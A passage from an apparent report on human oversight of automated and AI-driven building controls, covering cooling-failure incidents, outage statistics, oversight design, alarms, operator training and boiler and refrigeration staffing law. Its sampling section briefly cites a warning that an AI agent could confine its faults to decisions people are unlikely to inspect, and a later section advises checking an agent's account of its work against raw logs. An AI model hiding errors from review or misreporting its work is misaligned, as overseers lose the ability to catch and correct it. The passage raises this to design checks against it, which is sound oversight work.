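Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, and sorted the remaining failures by speed. If a process has to keep going, like an aircraft in flight, a person can take over as long as the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that does its damage within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

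When operators have less than minutes but more than seconds to respond, she allowed that they might "buy time" with responses they had practised until they could do them without thinking. This takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and someone must have foreseen every type of failure. If the response needs more actions than a person has time for, automation has to do some of them.

The table applies her approach to buildings. The times are rough estimates, and local conditions can change them a good deal.

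| Place | Failure | Time before harm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Heating stops in winter | Most of a day | Fallback control, then a technician on call |
| Hospital ward | Cooling stops in a heatwave | A few hours | Engineers on site or close by, while nurses move the frailest patients |
| Operating theatre | Airflow or humidity control fails | Minutes | A standby fan starts, and surgeons postpone the next operation |
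| Laboratory freezer | Compressor stops | Several hours | Somebody moves the samples to another freezer |
| Laboratory fume cupboard | Extract fan stops | Seconds | An alarm sounds, and the user closes the front and steps away |
| Data centre | All cooling stops | Minutes, or seconds with liquid cooling | Standby cooling starts, or computers shut down |

One building can appear in several rows. When control fails in a hospital, the offices can wait until morning but the operating theatres can't. An owner who classes the whole site by the rooms that can wait longest will have too few staff, and one who classes it by the most urgent rooms will pay engineers to sit near rooms that don't need them.

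A skilled engineer nearby is most valuable for failures that take between about ten minutes and a few hours to cause harm. The fastest failures are a weaker reason to have a resident engineer, because they can cause harm before the engineer arrives. When a fume cupboard stops extracting vapour, for example, an engineer in the basement is too far away to help, so the automation has to work and the chemist standing at the cupboard has to know what to do.

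Automatic shutdown causes little disruption in some places and a great deal in others. A server can switch itself off before it overheats, but this stops whatever it was running.

### The cooling failure that halted CME's markets

In November 2025 a cooling failure stopped trading for about ten hours at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CME rents space for its computers in a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, which it sold to the data-centre company CyrusOne in 2016.

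The trouble began on 26 November, the day before Thanksgiving, when staff and contractors prepared the cooling towers for freezing weather. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), they did not follow the standard procedure for draining the towers, and the cooling system became overloaded. Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. on the 27th. CME announced the halt at 8:41 that evening, local time, more than 16 hours later. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was over 38 °C inside despite the frigid weather.

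The server-room calculation gives minutes, not 16 hours, but it assumes that all the cooling stops at once. Aurora seems to have lost its cooling gradually. If the 100 kW room lost only 5 per cent of its cooling, the surplus heat would be 5 kW, and the room and its racks would warm by about 3 °C an hour. That leaves people time to respond, but their response may not help. CME stated that the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually led several chillers to fail.

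CME could also have switched to its backup data centre near New York instead of waiting for the repair. It chose not to because the information it had suggested a short outage. Moving an exchange is complicated, so waiting was reasonable if the cooling was about to return. But people making repairs are often too optimistic about when they will finish. An exchange could avoid relying on their estimate by deciding in advance to move once the room reaches a certain temperature.

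People therefore caused the failure, and their first attempts to fix it made it worse. People also ended it, with CyrusOne sending in more engineers, restarting several chillers at limited capacity and bringing in temporary cooling equipment.

Supporters of automation can point out that the site did not automate critical functions. This comes from a Bloomberg account in Carrier Management (2025), based partly on a confidential report, which describes a facility about two decades old. Industry executives told Bloomberg that the incident shows what can happen without basic automatic temperature controls or systems that can override human lapses. A control sequence that checked each step of the changeover might well have prevented the outage.

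Others can point to CyrusOne's outsourcing of facilities operations at roughly 50 North American data centres to the property company JLL. Some executives had argued that this would give every site the same procedures, while others feared that the quality of service would suffer. Some potential tenants went elsewhere partly because they wanted more of CyrusOne's own people on site for emergencies. None of this shows that CyrusOne's own employees would have drained the towers correctly, but people were on site throughout, so having them there wasn't enough.

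CyrusOne's remedies address both explanations. It has rewritten its cold-weather procedures, added engineers on site, increased training and begun to strengthen the plant. The public account may still change, because it rests on a report few people have seen and on statements by two companies, each with an interest in where the blame falls.

### Hospitals in hot weather

Several chillers failed at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, on 24 June 2026, during a heatwave. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) declared a critical incident as operating theatres, scanners, heart-catheter laboratories and computer systems grew too hot. It postponed some planned care, but emergency services stayed open. Engineers were already on site when the trust announced the incident, and the chillers were running again by the next day. However, the trust reported that critical equipment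 and systems were taking much longer than normal to cool down, and it did not end the incident until 27 June.

The heat stored in a building explains part of this delay. A heavy structure warms slowly, which gives people time at the start, but the chillers later have to remove all the heat it has absorbed. They can do this only with capacity they don't need for the day's ordinary load. If a building has stored five hours' worth of that load and its chillers have 10 per cent to spare, they need

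5 hours ÷ 0.10 = 50 hours

to catch up. In a heatwave the spare capacity may be close to nothing. A fast response therefore helps more than it seems to, because each hour without cooling can add many hours of recovery. Portsmouth also shows that a fast response may not be enough, so the owner still needs spare chillers and good maintenance.

A fault in a chilled-water line disabled cooling in the main tower of Rush University Medical Center in Chicago at about 11 a.m. during a July heatwave, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Rush hospital cancels surgeries after air-conditioning failure*. The hospital diverted ambulances and cancelled many operations, losing most of a day's surgery. FOX 32 Chicago's *Rush University cooling system restored after failure halts surgeries, diverts ambulances* reports that the system was repaired about four hours later, at about 3 p.m., and that the hospital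 was accepting ambulances again by 8:45 p.m.

The staff at Weiss Memorial, another Chicago hospital, had far more time to respond than they used. *Chicago Hospital Loses Air Conditioning During Heat Wave* (Zimmerman, 2025) reports that when they turned on the air conditioning for the first time that year, they found three of the four chillers were not working properly. Indoor temperatures reached 32 °C. According to *Chicago Hospital Evacuated After HVAC Failure* (Wardon), the hospital discharged or transferred all 45 inpatients and expected repairs to take up to two weeks. Hospital officials blamed years of deferred maintenance. An engineer who tested the chillers in early spring could have given the hospital weeks to find the $250,000 it needed.

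Humidity can ruin sterile supplies while the temperature is still acceptable, and the cooling formula doesn't account for it. In July 2016, a malfunction at Lancaster General Hospital in Pennsylvania pumped humid air into operating rooms. Insurance Journal (2016) reports an estimated $13.5 million in damage, not counting repairs to the air conditioning, and surgery delays of at least five days. An owner who sets alarms and staffing by temperature alone could badly overestimate the time available to respond in such rooms.

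### A rescue and a lockout

At Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, staff limited the damage from a failure that automatic systems had spread (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2025). A fault in an uninterruptible power supply, which supplies power until the generators start, shut down every chiller and water pump serving a data centre. Staff noticed when the diesel generators came on. As the room overheated, the computing staff began to shut down machines to reduce the heat. In the 100 kW room, switching off half the computers would halve the rate of warming and so double the time left.

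Meanwhile, facilities staff traced the fault to a blown inverter, a part that turns battery power into mains-type current. They switched the affected circuits to a bypass that connects directly to the public supply, then restarted the pumps and chillers, and finally the computers. On the bypass, a significant dip in the public supply could take the computers down. Before anyone knew why the inverter had failed, the staff had to weigh that risk against leaving the room without cooling.

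Brookhaven had three sets of chillers and pumps, and it was still unclear why all three had stopped. Spare machines protect a site only if the same fault can't disable all of them. An automatic system could have shut down the computers as well, and perhaps sooner. Finding a safe way to restore the power was harder to automate because it depended on a combination of failures that the designers presumably hadn't expected.

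A cyberattack can disable the automatic response and the operator's controls at the same time. In 2021 attackers locked a German engineering firm out of the automation system it had built for an office building, the security news site Dark Reading reported that December. They erased about three-quarters of the devices, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers, and locked them with the system's own security key. People had to turn the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers. The specialist company Limes Security eventually recovered the key from the memory of a locked device.

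Fallback control would not have helped, because it would have run on the devices the attackers had erased. The building needed somebody on site who knew where the breakers were, and a security specialist who could work on a device anywhere. The delay was a nuisance in an office, but the same attack on an operating theatre's ventilation controls would leave people only minutes to find a manual switch, if the designers had provided one.

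### What the outage surveys count

These cases made the news because they went badly, so they can't show how often people cause failures. Surveys by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and trains their staff, give a broader picture. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked operators how far human error had contributed to their significant outages over three years. Of 220 respondents, 92 per cent called it at least a minor contributor, and about three in ten called it a major one. When asked about the most common forms of error, 59 per cent cited staff failing to follow procedures, as at Aurora, and 36 per cent cited incorrect procedures.

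The 92 per cent figure does not mean that people caused 92 per cent of outages. The Uptime Institute doesn't treat human error as a root cause, because it is hard to separate from other causes. If a generator fails to start after a botched service, the survey normally counts that as a power failure. In its July survey, 56 per cent of the operators who had suffered an outage blamed power for the most recent one, and 89 per cent thought that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. The same outage can appear in all these figures.

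The figures also leave out the failures people prevented, which is a more serious problem for anyone using them to argue for fewer staff. The institute keeps a confidential database of incidents, most of which never became outages, but it excludes those near misses from its analysis. In an invented example, a site has 100 faults a year that would each stop the service if nobody acted. The staff fix 96 of them in time and miss four, and their own mistakes cause six more outages. A survey would find ten outages, all involving human error, although there would have been 100 without the staff.

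If automation could instead handle 95 of the 100 faults by itself, the site would have five outages without its staff and ten with them. An owner choosing between the two arrangements needs to know how many faults the automation can handle alone, and the surveys don't measure that. The share of operators who see a lower risk of human error as a benefit of using AI fell by 11 percentage points in a year, to 40 per cent.

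Outages are becoming less common at the average data centre. In the July survey, Donnellan and colleagues found that 47 per cent of operators had suffered an impactful outage in the previous three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. DCD's headline, *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, can also be true, because the number of data centres is growing fast and total incidents rise with it.

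All these figures come from data centres, which have more spare equipment than most buildings but less time to respond when control fails. Nobody publishes a comparable survey of offices, where people outside the building rarely hear about a boiler failure.

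## How people can oversee a system that acts all the time

Like Google's cooling software, an optimiser that chooses new settings every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If an operator spent two minutes approving each one, the work would take

288 × 2 minutes = 576 minutes = 9.6 hours

a day for one plant. That is more than a full shift, and the requests would keep coming all night, so several people would have to take turns. Whoever was on duty would have three minutes between one approval and the next request, which is too short for a visit to the plant room.

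Requests for approval can't wait until morning, because a decision to start the heating at 5:00 is useless at 8:00. If each approval took ten seconds, the operator would spend only 48 minutes a day on them, but ten seconds is just enough to see that a number looks normal. A faulty thermometer often produces normal-looking numbers. An operator working at that speed would catch few of the software's mistakes but would still be responsible for them.

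### What makes oversight meaningful

Oversight is meaningful when people have the information, time, skill and authority to change what a system does. This idea draws heavily on the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for an effective overseer:

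- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including what an intervention would do.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk.

An operator may only appear to meet the first condition. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. In a building, an example would be a "reject" button that cancels a setpoint only until the optimiser sends the same one five minutes later.

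These conditions come from conceptual analysis, but an experiment gives them some support. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns how people felt, so it doesn't show that real authority would have made them better at preventing crashes. It does suggest that operators who are responsible in name only may not feel responsible.

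*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that people are more likely to want to oversee a system well if the work is satisfying and they can master it. Watching a screen all night offers little satisfaction or chance for mastery, so an owner would do better to combine oversight with rounds and repairs.

### What people can check instead

The 288 daily settings follow from a few longer-lasting choices, which people have time to examine. The owner's objectives, such as how much discomfort is acceptable to save energy, may change once a year. Operating limits need attention when a room gets a new use. The operating mode may change a few times a week, for example from normal running to fallback control. Exceptions, such as a decision the software can't make within its limits, need someone's attention when they occur. People can check the rest afterwards by sampling past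 decisions and examining the building's results over several weeks.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework written partly in response to the EU's AI Act, similarly separates real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In a building, the duty engineer who stops a bad setting provides real-time oversight, and the controls engineer who notices a pattern and changes the software provides systemic oversight. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts.

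A weekly sample can be small, but the owner should understand what it will miss. The optimiser makes 2,016 decisions a week, and an analyst might examine 20 of them at random. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that the sample contains a wrong one is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

If a bad sensor is spoiling one decision in ten, the chance is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Random samples therefore catch lasting problems but miss isolated mistakes. Missing those is acceptable in most rooms, because a single bad setting lasts five minutes, which is too short to change the temperature much. The analyst is more likely to catch them by also reviewing decisions that pushed against a limit or relied on incomplete data. Some of the sample should stay random, because Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI agent could confine its problems to decisions it predicts people won't inspect.

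They also recommend showing related actions together, because an analyst can judge a whole morning start-up more easily than 30 separate setpoints. To find out whether reviews have become a formality, they suggest tracking review times and looking for people who approve as much as before in less and less time. An analyst who gets through 20 decisions in four minutes has probably stopped examining them.

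Reviewing a system's results over weeks can reveal faults that no single decision shows, such as a leaking heating valve. But a monthly energy report achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The owner can decide beforehand to require an inspection whenever gas use is 10 per cent above the level expected for the weather two weeks running.

### Operating limits and the check that enforces them

People who know the plant should set the system's limits. A controls engineer knows the safe range of a fan, while a technician may know that the end rooms of one wing get too little air when duct pressure falls below 300 pascals. At the Las Vegas courthouse, a minimum duct pressure agreed with the site's engineers might have prevented the muggy rooms.

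The limits should restrict how fast a setting may change and how often a chiller may start, as well as the range allowed for each setting. Zech and colleagues point out that rapid setpoint changes and frequent switching wear out equipment. Some combinations of settings also need a rule, because heating and cooling can each be within range but waste energy when they run together.

Liu and Xu propose giving AI less authority as risk rises. It decides low-risk matters alone, works under human supervision on moderate ones, and only advises on the most serious. In a hospital, an optimiser might choose start times for the offices by itself and adjust the central water temperature within narrow limits, while people decide every change to operating-theatre ventilation. This grading suits planned changes but not emergencies that allow only seconds, when an automatic response has to come first.

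The BAS or a local controller should check each command from the optimiser against its own copy of the limits. If the optimiser's vendor can change that copy remotely, the check is no longer independent. Google's cooling system is the best practical precedent for checking commands twice, although its success doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed.

Limits can be so wide that they never block anything. Once a month, the controls engineer can send a forbidden command to a harmless piece of equipment and confirm that the controller rejects it. If the log shows that an optimiser spends half its time at a limit, either the limit is too tight or people should reconsider the objective.

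### Fallback control that works on the day

Zech and colleagues recommend that the plant switch to conservative rules when the quality of its data falls below a threshold. Researchers have built such protection into experiments. For instance, the control software in *Quiver* (2016) returned a building to its original behaviour if an experiment failed.

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes validating fallback control through drills and simulation before the main system goes live. He also recommends a shadow trial, in which the new controller calculates settings without sending them to the plant. Zech and colleagues say shadow deployment doesn't work for heating and cooling. These positions are partly compatible, because a shadow trial can show whether the alarms and displays work and whether the optimiser produces absurd settings. It can't show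 how the rooms would respond to those settings, because they are never applied.

There is little field evidence for any of this. Mushkani tested his proposals only in simulations with synthetic data, and Zech and colleagues say their practices still need validation in real buildings. An owner can test fallback control directly by switching the optimiser off for several hours on a cold morning and again on a hot afternoon. A test in mild weather proves little, because almost any settings will keep the rooms comfortable.

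### Overrides with a reason and an end

Forgotten overrides are partly a design problem. Many BASs communicate through BACnet, a standard protocol that gives each command a priority. According to *Quiver*, a high-priority command stays in force until someone releases it, so by default an operator's temporary fix does not expire.

For *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems*, Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal (2016) interviewed ten people who worked with BASs at American universities, a county government and two companies. One consultant said that operators often intend an override to be temporary, get too busy to fix the cause, and leave it in place "for weeks or years". The systems gave them no way to attach a note. An energy manager suggested that when someone enters an override, the BAS should immediately estimate its cost and ask them to confirm it.

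A better override would include a name, a reason and an expiry time. Mushkani's rules let a duty engineer pause an algorithm for up to four hours if there is an immediate risk, after which someone must review the pause. In one of his simulations, older people use a community centre until 22:00, but the schedule lowers the heating at 20:00. An override keeps them warm for the last two hours and uses an extra 77 kWh, which costs about $8.50 at the 11 cents per kWh used earlier. If the override expired at 22:00, the cost would not keep growing.

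Letting an override expire automatically can also be dangerous. If an operator has set a fan to high speed because a valve is stuck, and the override ends at 2:00 with the valve still stuck, the rooms will overheat. The BAS should therefore warn someone before an override expires, and an override that protects people or equipment should stay in place until a person releases it.

Staff may also type "as requested" in the reason box and renew the same override every day. A simple remedy is to have the system open a repair job at the third renewal. The fault then goes to someone who can fix it, and the operator doesn't have to remember it.

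### Alarms and the people who answer them

One operator showed Balaji and colleagues a system that had accumulated more than 100,000 alerts. Reading them at one minute each would take about 1,667 hours, most of a working year. According to ACHR News, a trade magazine for heating and cooling contractors, the causes of such overload include badly chosen thresholds and undefined priorities.

An alarm's priority should depend on the consequences of the problem it reports. A deviation of 1 °C may matter more in an operating theatre than 4 °C in a corridor. ASHRAE (2020) lowered the standard priority of high and low room-temperature alarms in Guideline 36 from Levels 2 and 3 to Levels 3 and 4, where a higher number means less urgent. That is sensible for ordinary rooms, but a hospital would need to raise the priority again for some of its rooms.

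One failure can also set off hundreds of alarms. When a boiler plant stops, every room it serves may report a low temperature. ACHR News describes hierarchical suppression, which hides these secondary alarms and shows only the boiler's, though it takes a lot of programming. Suppression could hide an unrelated fault, so a room's alarm needs to reappear if the room stays cold after the boiler restarts.

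Some automatic protections stay on until a person acknowledges the alarm. ACHR News gives the example of a software "freezestat", which protects the coils in an air-handling unit from freezing. Acknowledging the alarm returns the unit to normal operation. This step is meant to ensure that someone investigates first, but an operator who clicks "acknowledge" from home without doing so could put the coils at risk again.

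Every serious alarm needs to reach a named person. The *Building Automation Alarm Management Tool* from ASHE, the US society for hospital engineers, helps members define the risk, response and escalation for each type of alarm, including what happens when nobody acknowledges it. The time available limits how many people the system can call. If a hospital's computer room will overheat in 40 minutes, and someone needs 10 minutes to get there and 20 to start portable cooling, that leaves 10 minutes to find that person, enough to try two people at five minutes per call.

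Naming several overseers can weaken responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their planning template to a hiring system, they found a risk that its two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. The rota should therefore name one person at a time, with authority to switch the optimiser off without asking the vendor. Mitchell and colleagues say that an overseer shouldn't benefit from approving the system's output. A contractor paid a share of the energy savings is therefore a poor choice to decide whether the optimiser stays on.

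### What a second automated system can check

Software can do much of the routine checking. It can compare every command with the limits, flag a thermometer whose reading differs from those nearby, and replay a past decision in a digital twin. It can also compare an AI agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. These checks run on all 2,016 decisions a week, whereas a person can examine only a few.

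Two checkers are much less than twice as good if they share a weakness. Take two programs that each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Now let half of each program's misses come from a shared source, such as the same wrong thermometer. Then 5 per cent of all faults are invisible to both. Each program misses 5 of the other 95 in every 100, so the share that both miss is

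0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95)² ≈ 5.3%

The second checker has cut the misses by about half, although the owner might have expected it to cut them by nine-tenths. A third program using the same thermometer could never bring misses below 5 per cent.

People can share the weakness too. Gan and Gan give the example of a human reviewer and a second model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. An operator who checks the optimiser on a screen fed by the faulty thermometer has the same problem. Protection then has to come from separate evidence, such as a portable thermometer, the utility's meter or a nurse who reports that the ward feels damp. An owner should therefore pay for independent measurements before buying a third layer of software.

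### Keeping the overseers competent

Four kinds of exercise can maintain the skills that oversight needs.

| Method | Main cost | Evidence | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working unaided for part of a shift | Staff time and a little energy | Recent practice predicts pilots' manual skill, but nobody has tested it in buildings | Everyday diagnosis and choice of settings |
| Simulator or digital twin | Building the model and keeping it accurate | Good results for specific skills in medical training | Rare or dangerous faults |
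| Drill on the real plant | Several people's time and some risk to comfort | Long use in high-risk industries, with little evidence from buildings | Fallback control, contact lists and manual switches |
| Planted faults | Preparing realistic cases | An established way to measure detection, but weaker as training | Finding out whether people notice |

Working without the optimiser costs less in a building than in a refinery. If the plant uses $1,000 of energy a day and the optimiser saves 10 per cent, an hour without it costs about $4, much less than the engineer's pay for that hour. But buildings respond slowly, so an operator who chooses settings by hand for an hour may not see the result in that time. The operator could instead choose the next day's start time, write down the reason, and compare the choice with the optimiser's and with the next morning's temperatures.

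Simulators are better for practising faults that nobody wants to cause on purpose. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical training for specific skills. The result may not transfer to a building model that leaves out the real building's sticking valves and mislabelled sensors. A cheap alternative is to replay stored data from the building's past failures.

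Planted faults are mainly a way to test operators. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an operator who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the test. If managers punish misses, operators will look for planted faults and neglect other work.

### How much recent practice to require

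Some occupations have legal minimums for time on shift. In the US, *Conditions of licenses* (eCFR, July 2026 text) requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, a total of 56 or 60 hours. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers. The hours may change, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was planning to propose revisions to its operator-licence rules (NRC slides, 2026).

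eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. They may do these in an approved simulator. After a lapse, a pilot has to repeat them under supervision, with a simulated engine failure during at least one take-off.

Operators with recent experience may still have had little practice working without automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Gan and Gan report that, three years later, government auditors found the agency poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so. Reactor operators also take an annual operating test, which comes closer to measuring whether they still have the skill.

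The most useful precedent for buildings is the part of the reactor rule that requires far less practice where the regulator judges the demands to be lower. Operators of non-power reactors, such as those used for research, need only four hours of practice a quarter, and six supervised hours after a lapse.

An office could reasonably adopt something similar, with one hour a month of unaided diagnosis for each person who oversees the plant and one fallback drill a year. A hospital could add a second drill and an annual test on critical equipment. After a long absence, an overseer would tour the plant and work one supervised shift. Contractors could count diagnosis in other buildings towards their hours, but they would still need the tour to learn what has changed in this one.

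No study supports exactly one hour a month. The Lamar students lost much of their skill within two weeks, so operators might need more, though the students were beginners doing a different task. An owner could start with an hour a month and change it if test scores fall.

### An oversight plan for one hospital

In a hypothetical hospital, an optimiser controls the central plant and the ventilation of wards and offices, while people set the ventilation of the operating theatres. Five engineers share the shifts, with one on duty at all times. The hours below are estimates and exclude repairs and urgent alarms.

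| Who | What they check | How often | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Exceptions, overrides and changes of mode | 15 minutes at each of three daily handovers | 5.3 |
| Remote analyst | 20 past decisions, half of them random | Weekly, 10 minutes each | 3.3 |
| All five engineers | Stored fault cases, before seeing the software's diagnosis | One hour each a month | 1.2 |
| Controls engineer | Refusal of a forbidden command, and limits the optimiser keeps reaching | Two hours a month | 0.5 |
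| Facility manager | Temperature, humidity, energy use and complaints | Two hours a month | 0.5 |
| Facility manager and a senior nurse | Operating limits and priorities | Two hours each a quarter, and when a room changes use | 0.3 |
| Four staff | Fallback drill | Four hours, twice a year | 0.6 |

The total is about 12 hours a week, compared with 67 for approving every decision at two minutes each. People can do most of this work well, because they have time to think or a definite question to answer.

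At 2:00 one night, the thermometer on the chilled-water supply starts to read 2 °C too low. The plant now delivers water at 9 °C while the screen shows 7 °C, and the local check accepts every command because it uses the same reading. Warmer water removes less moisture from the air, so humidity rises in the wards. At 3:00 a humidity alarm reaches the duty engineer. If she doesn't acknowledge it within five minutes, the system calls the facility manager.

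She measures the water with a portable thermometer and finds the error. Fallback control wouldn't help, since it relies on the same faulty sensor. She overrides the setpoint to 5 °C, which gives water at 7 °C. She then records the reason and sets a reminder for 10:00. The override stays on until a technician has replaced the sensor and released the override.

The hospital can test the whole arrangement by staging a milder fault. Twice a month, at unannounced times, someone outside the duty team adds 3 °C to the reading from one office thermometer. A colleague watches the true temperature and ends the test if the room becomes too uncomfortable. To pass, the staff must find the error within 24 hours without replacing working thermometers, and signed checklists don't count toward a pass.

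If they find 20 of the 24 errors in a year, their detection rate is 83 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 64 to 93 per cent. The result can still distinguish good oversight from a formality, and each miss is worth investigating. Gaube and colleagues' conditions for monitoring and intervention suggest possible causes. The reading may never have reached the engineer's screen, or the engineer may have overlooked it or blamed the weather. Those failures call for better data, fewer alarms and more practice, respectively. If the engineer recognised the error but had no permission to override the optimiser, more training won't help, and the hospital needs to change the permission.

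## Who must be present and who is responsible in law

Owners can decide who may override an optimiser, but the law sometimes requires certain people to be in the building. Steam boilers can explode and refrigeration plant can leak toxic gas, so lawmakers set rules on leaving automatic plant unattended long before anyone used AI to run it. New York City, Ontario and Britain each take a different approach.

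### New York: a licensed person in the building

In New York City, a licensed engineer must be present whenever a high-pressure boiler runs. NYC Department of Buildings' *Buildings Bulletin 2022-012* (2022) explains the exception for small boilers. A steam boiler qualifies only if it makes less than 1,750 pounds (794 kg) of steam an hour and has less than 100 square feet of heating surface. A hot-water boiler must stay below 2 million Btu an hour (about 590 kW). The other conditions concern the safety valve, the boiler room, a carbon monoxide detector and whether the boiler stands alone. The size limits apply to the total for all boilers in one heating system, so two boilers that each make 1,000 pounds of steam an hour need an engineer.

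None of these conditions concerns how well the automatic controls work, so a better optimiser doesn't change the staffing requirement.

The New York City fire code distinguishes two kinds of supervision for refrigeration systems. Under personal supervision, a certified engineer stays in the building whenever the system runs. Under general supervision, the engineer is responsible for the system but can be elsewhere. The fire department's table (FDNY, 2023) requires personal supervision for an office cooling system installed since June 1957 if it uses a common refrigerant of low toxicity and has more than 50 horsepower (37 kW). This applies whether or not the system is automatic.

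Automation does reduce the supervision required for some older and industrial systems. If one of these holds between 50 and 200 pounds of the same kind of refrigerant, it needs general rather than personal supervision when it is fully automatic. To count as fully automatic, a system's regulating and safety devices need only work by themselves once it is running, a standard that nearly any modern chiller could meet.

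According to NYC Business' *Certificate of Qualification for Refrigerating System Operating Engineer (Q-01)*, nobody can personally supervise refrigerating systems in two buildings at once. A remote centre therefore can't take over this supervision, even with good data. Applicants for the certificate need a 200-hour course or a year's experience, and they take a written and a practical exam. They renew the certificate every three years, and the fire department may examine them again.

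### Ontario: fail-safe devices and a dispute over risk

*Ontario Regulation 219/01* (Government of Ontario, 2001) also defines attendance as physical presence, but it lets some plants run unattended if they are "guarded" by fail-safe devices. These devices stop a machine that passes a preset limit, sound an alarm and prevent a restart until somebody resets them by hand. A guarded steam boiler, for example, needs a low-water cut-off separate from the device that controls its water supply. Fail-safe devices must be hard-wired and independent of other control systems, and the owner must test them regularly under operating conditions. An AI optimiser therefore can't serve as the fail-safe device, and a fault in the optimiser shouldn't disable it.

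Permission to leave a plant unattended depends on the devices continuing to work. If one fails while the plant is unattended, the person in charge must either stop the plant or have the device repaired immediately while a qualified engineer stays there. The largest class of plant can't count as guarded. One person can't be the chief or shift engineer of plants on separate properties, so an analyst watching 80 buildings could not fill either post for all of them.

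Ontario Regulation 219/01 sets staffing by the plant's installed power, regardless of its other safety features. In 2020 the province added two optional alternatives, described in the Ontario Ministry of Government and Consumer Services' *Alternate Rules for Ontario Regulation 219/01 (Operating Engineers)* (2020). Under Path 1, the safety regulator, the Technical Standards and Safety Authority (TSSA), sets the attendance requirement from a risk score. The score accounts for the type of equipment, the plant's layout and who could be exposed to an accident, according to TSSA's *Alternate Rules O. Reg. 219/01*. Under Path 2, the owner writes a safety plan for the site, including its staffing, and a professional engineer must approve it before it goes to TSSA.

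Cold-storage companies use large refrigeration plants, so they had an interest in the change. *New TSSA Operating Engineers Regulation Officially Approved*, from their trade association, GCCA, describes concerns that the old regulation was too prescriptive, gave businesses no incentive to adopt new technology and worsened a shortage of operating engineers.

In *TSSA ignore calls from stakeholders and continues push for self-regulation of safety* (2020), the union Unifor called the change self-regulation, and Greg Black, president of a local branch of the operating engineers' union, warned that it could increase accidents. "Self-regulation" overstates the change, because TSSA has to approve and audit each plan. But Unifor cited an Auditor General's report that TSSA had done little to enforce boiler safety for almost 20 years. If TSSA can't judge the plans properly, its approval provides little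 protection.

A later review, *OE Path 2 Alternate Rules Review* (Byrne, 2024), gave that worry some support. It found that staff shortages had left only one person to do the technical review of each plan, and that person could overlook a risk. It was also unclear whether inspectors had the training to tell if a plant was following its plan. Byrne was TSSA's chief safety and risk officer, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems. Only four plants had applied in nearly four years, and TSSA had approved three. Applications took up to a year to prepare and required outside experts. Three plants are far too few to show whether the union was right about accidents or the owners about innovation.

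Byrne recommended encouraging more plants to apply, but TSSA's management did not want to appear to favour one path. TSSA has since changed its inspections for all plants. Under its *Operating Engineer Compliance Standard in Effect* (2026), inspectors return to check that owners have corrected high-risk problems, but not if they find only lesser ones. This policy is a reasonable use of scarce inspectors, but it relies on owners to correct the lesser problems by the deadline in the inspection report.

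Licensing rules can also make it harder to train new engineers. Ontario's original regulation generally counted experience only in attended plants, so each plant that became unattended left engineers with one fewer place to qualify. The 2020 rules let TSSA recognise experience from unattended plants too. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 89* now lets experience gained alongside an apprenticeship count towards the boiler licence, though applicants still need three years of supervised work. The operating engineers' union supported the change (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Brendan Ben, Business Representative of IUOE Local 30*, 2025).

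### Britain: supervision that follows a risk assessment

British employers use a risk assessment to decide how closely to supervise a steam boiler, and they have a legal duty to appoint enough trained people. *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), from the national safety regulator HSE, noted a significant increase in unmanned boilers and attributed it mainly to more reliable electronic controls. The industry rewrote its guidance that year. David Arnold of the Combustion Engineering Association, an educational charity, told Retreading Business (2012) that somebody with a laptop in Welwyn Garden City could in theory control a boiler plant in Manchester, about 250 km away.

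The current edition of the Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024) describes five levels of supervision. Owners who follow it will normally have done enough to comply with the law, although the guidance itself is not law.

| Protection on the boiler | Where the competent operator is | Who answers alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Very basic controls, or a boiler that is starting up | Beside the boiler the whole time | The operator |
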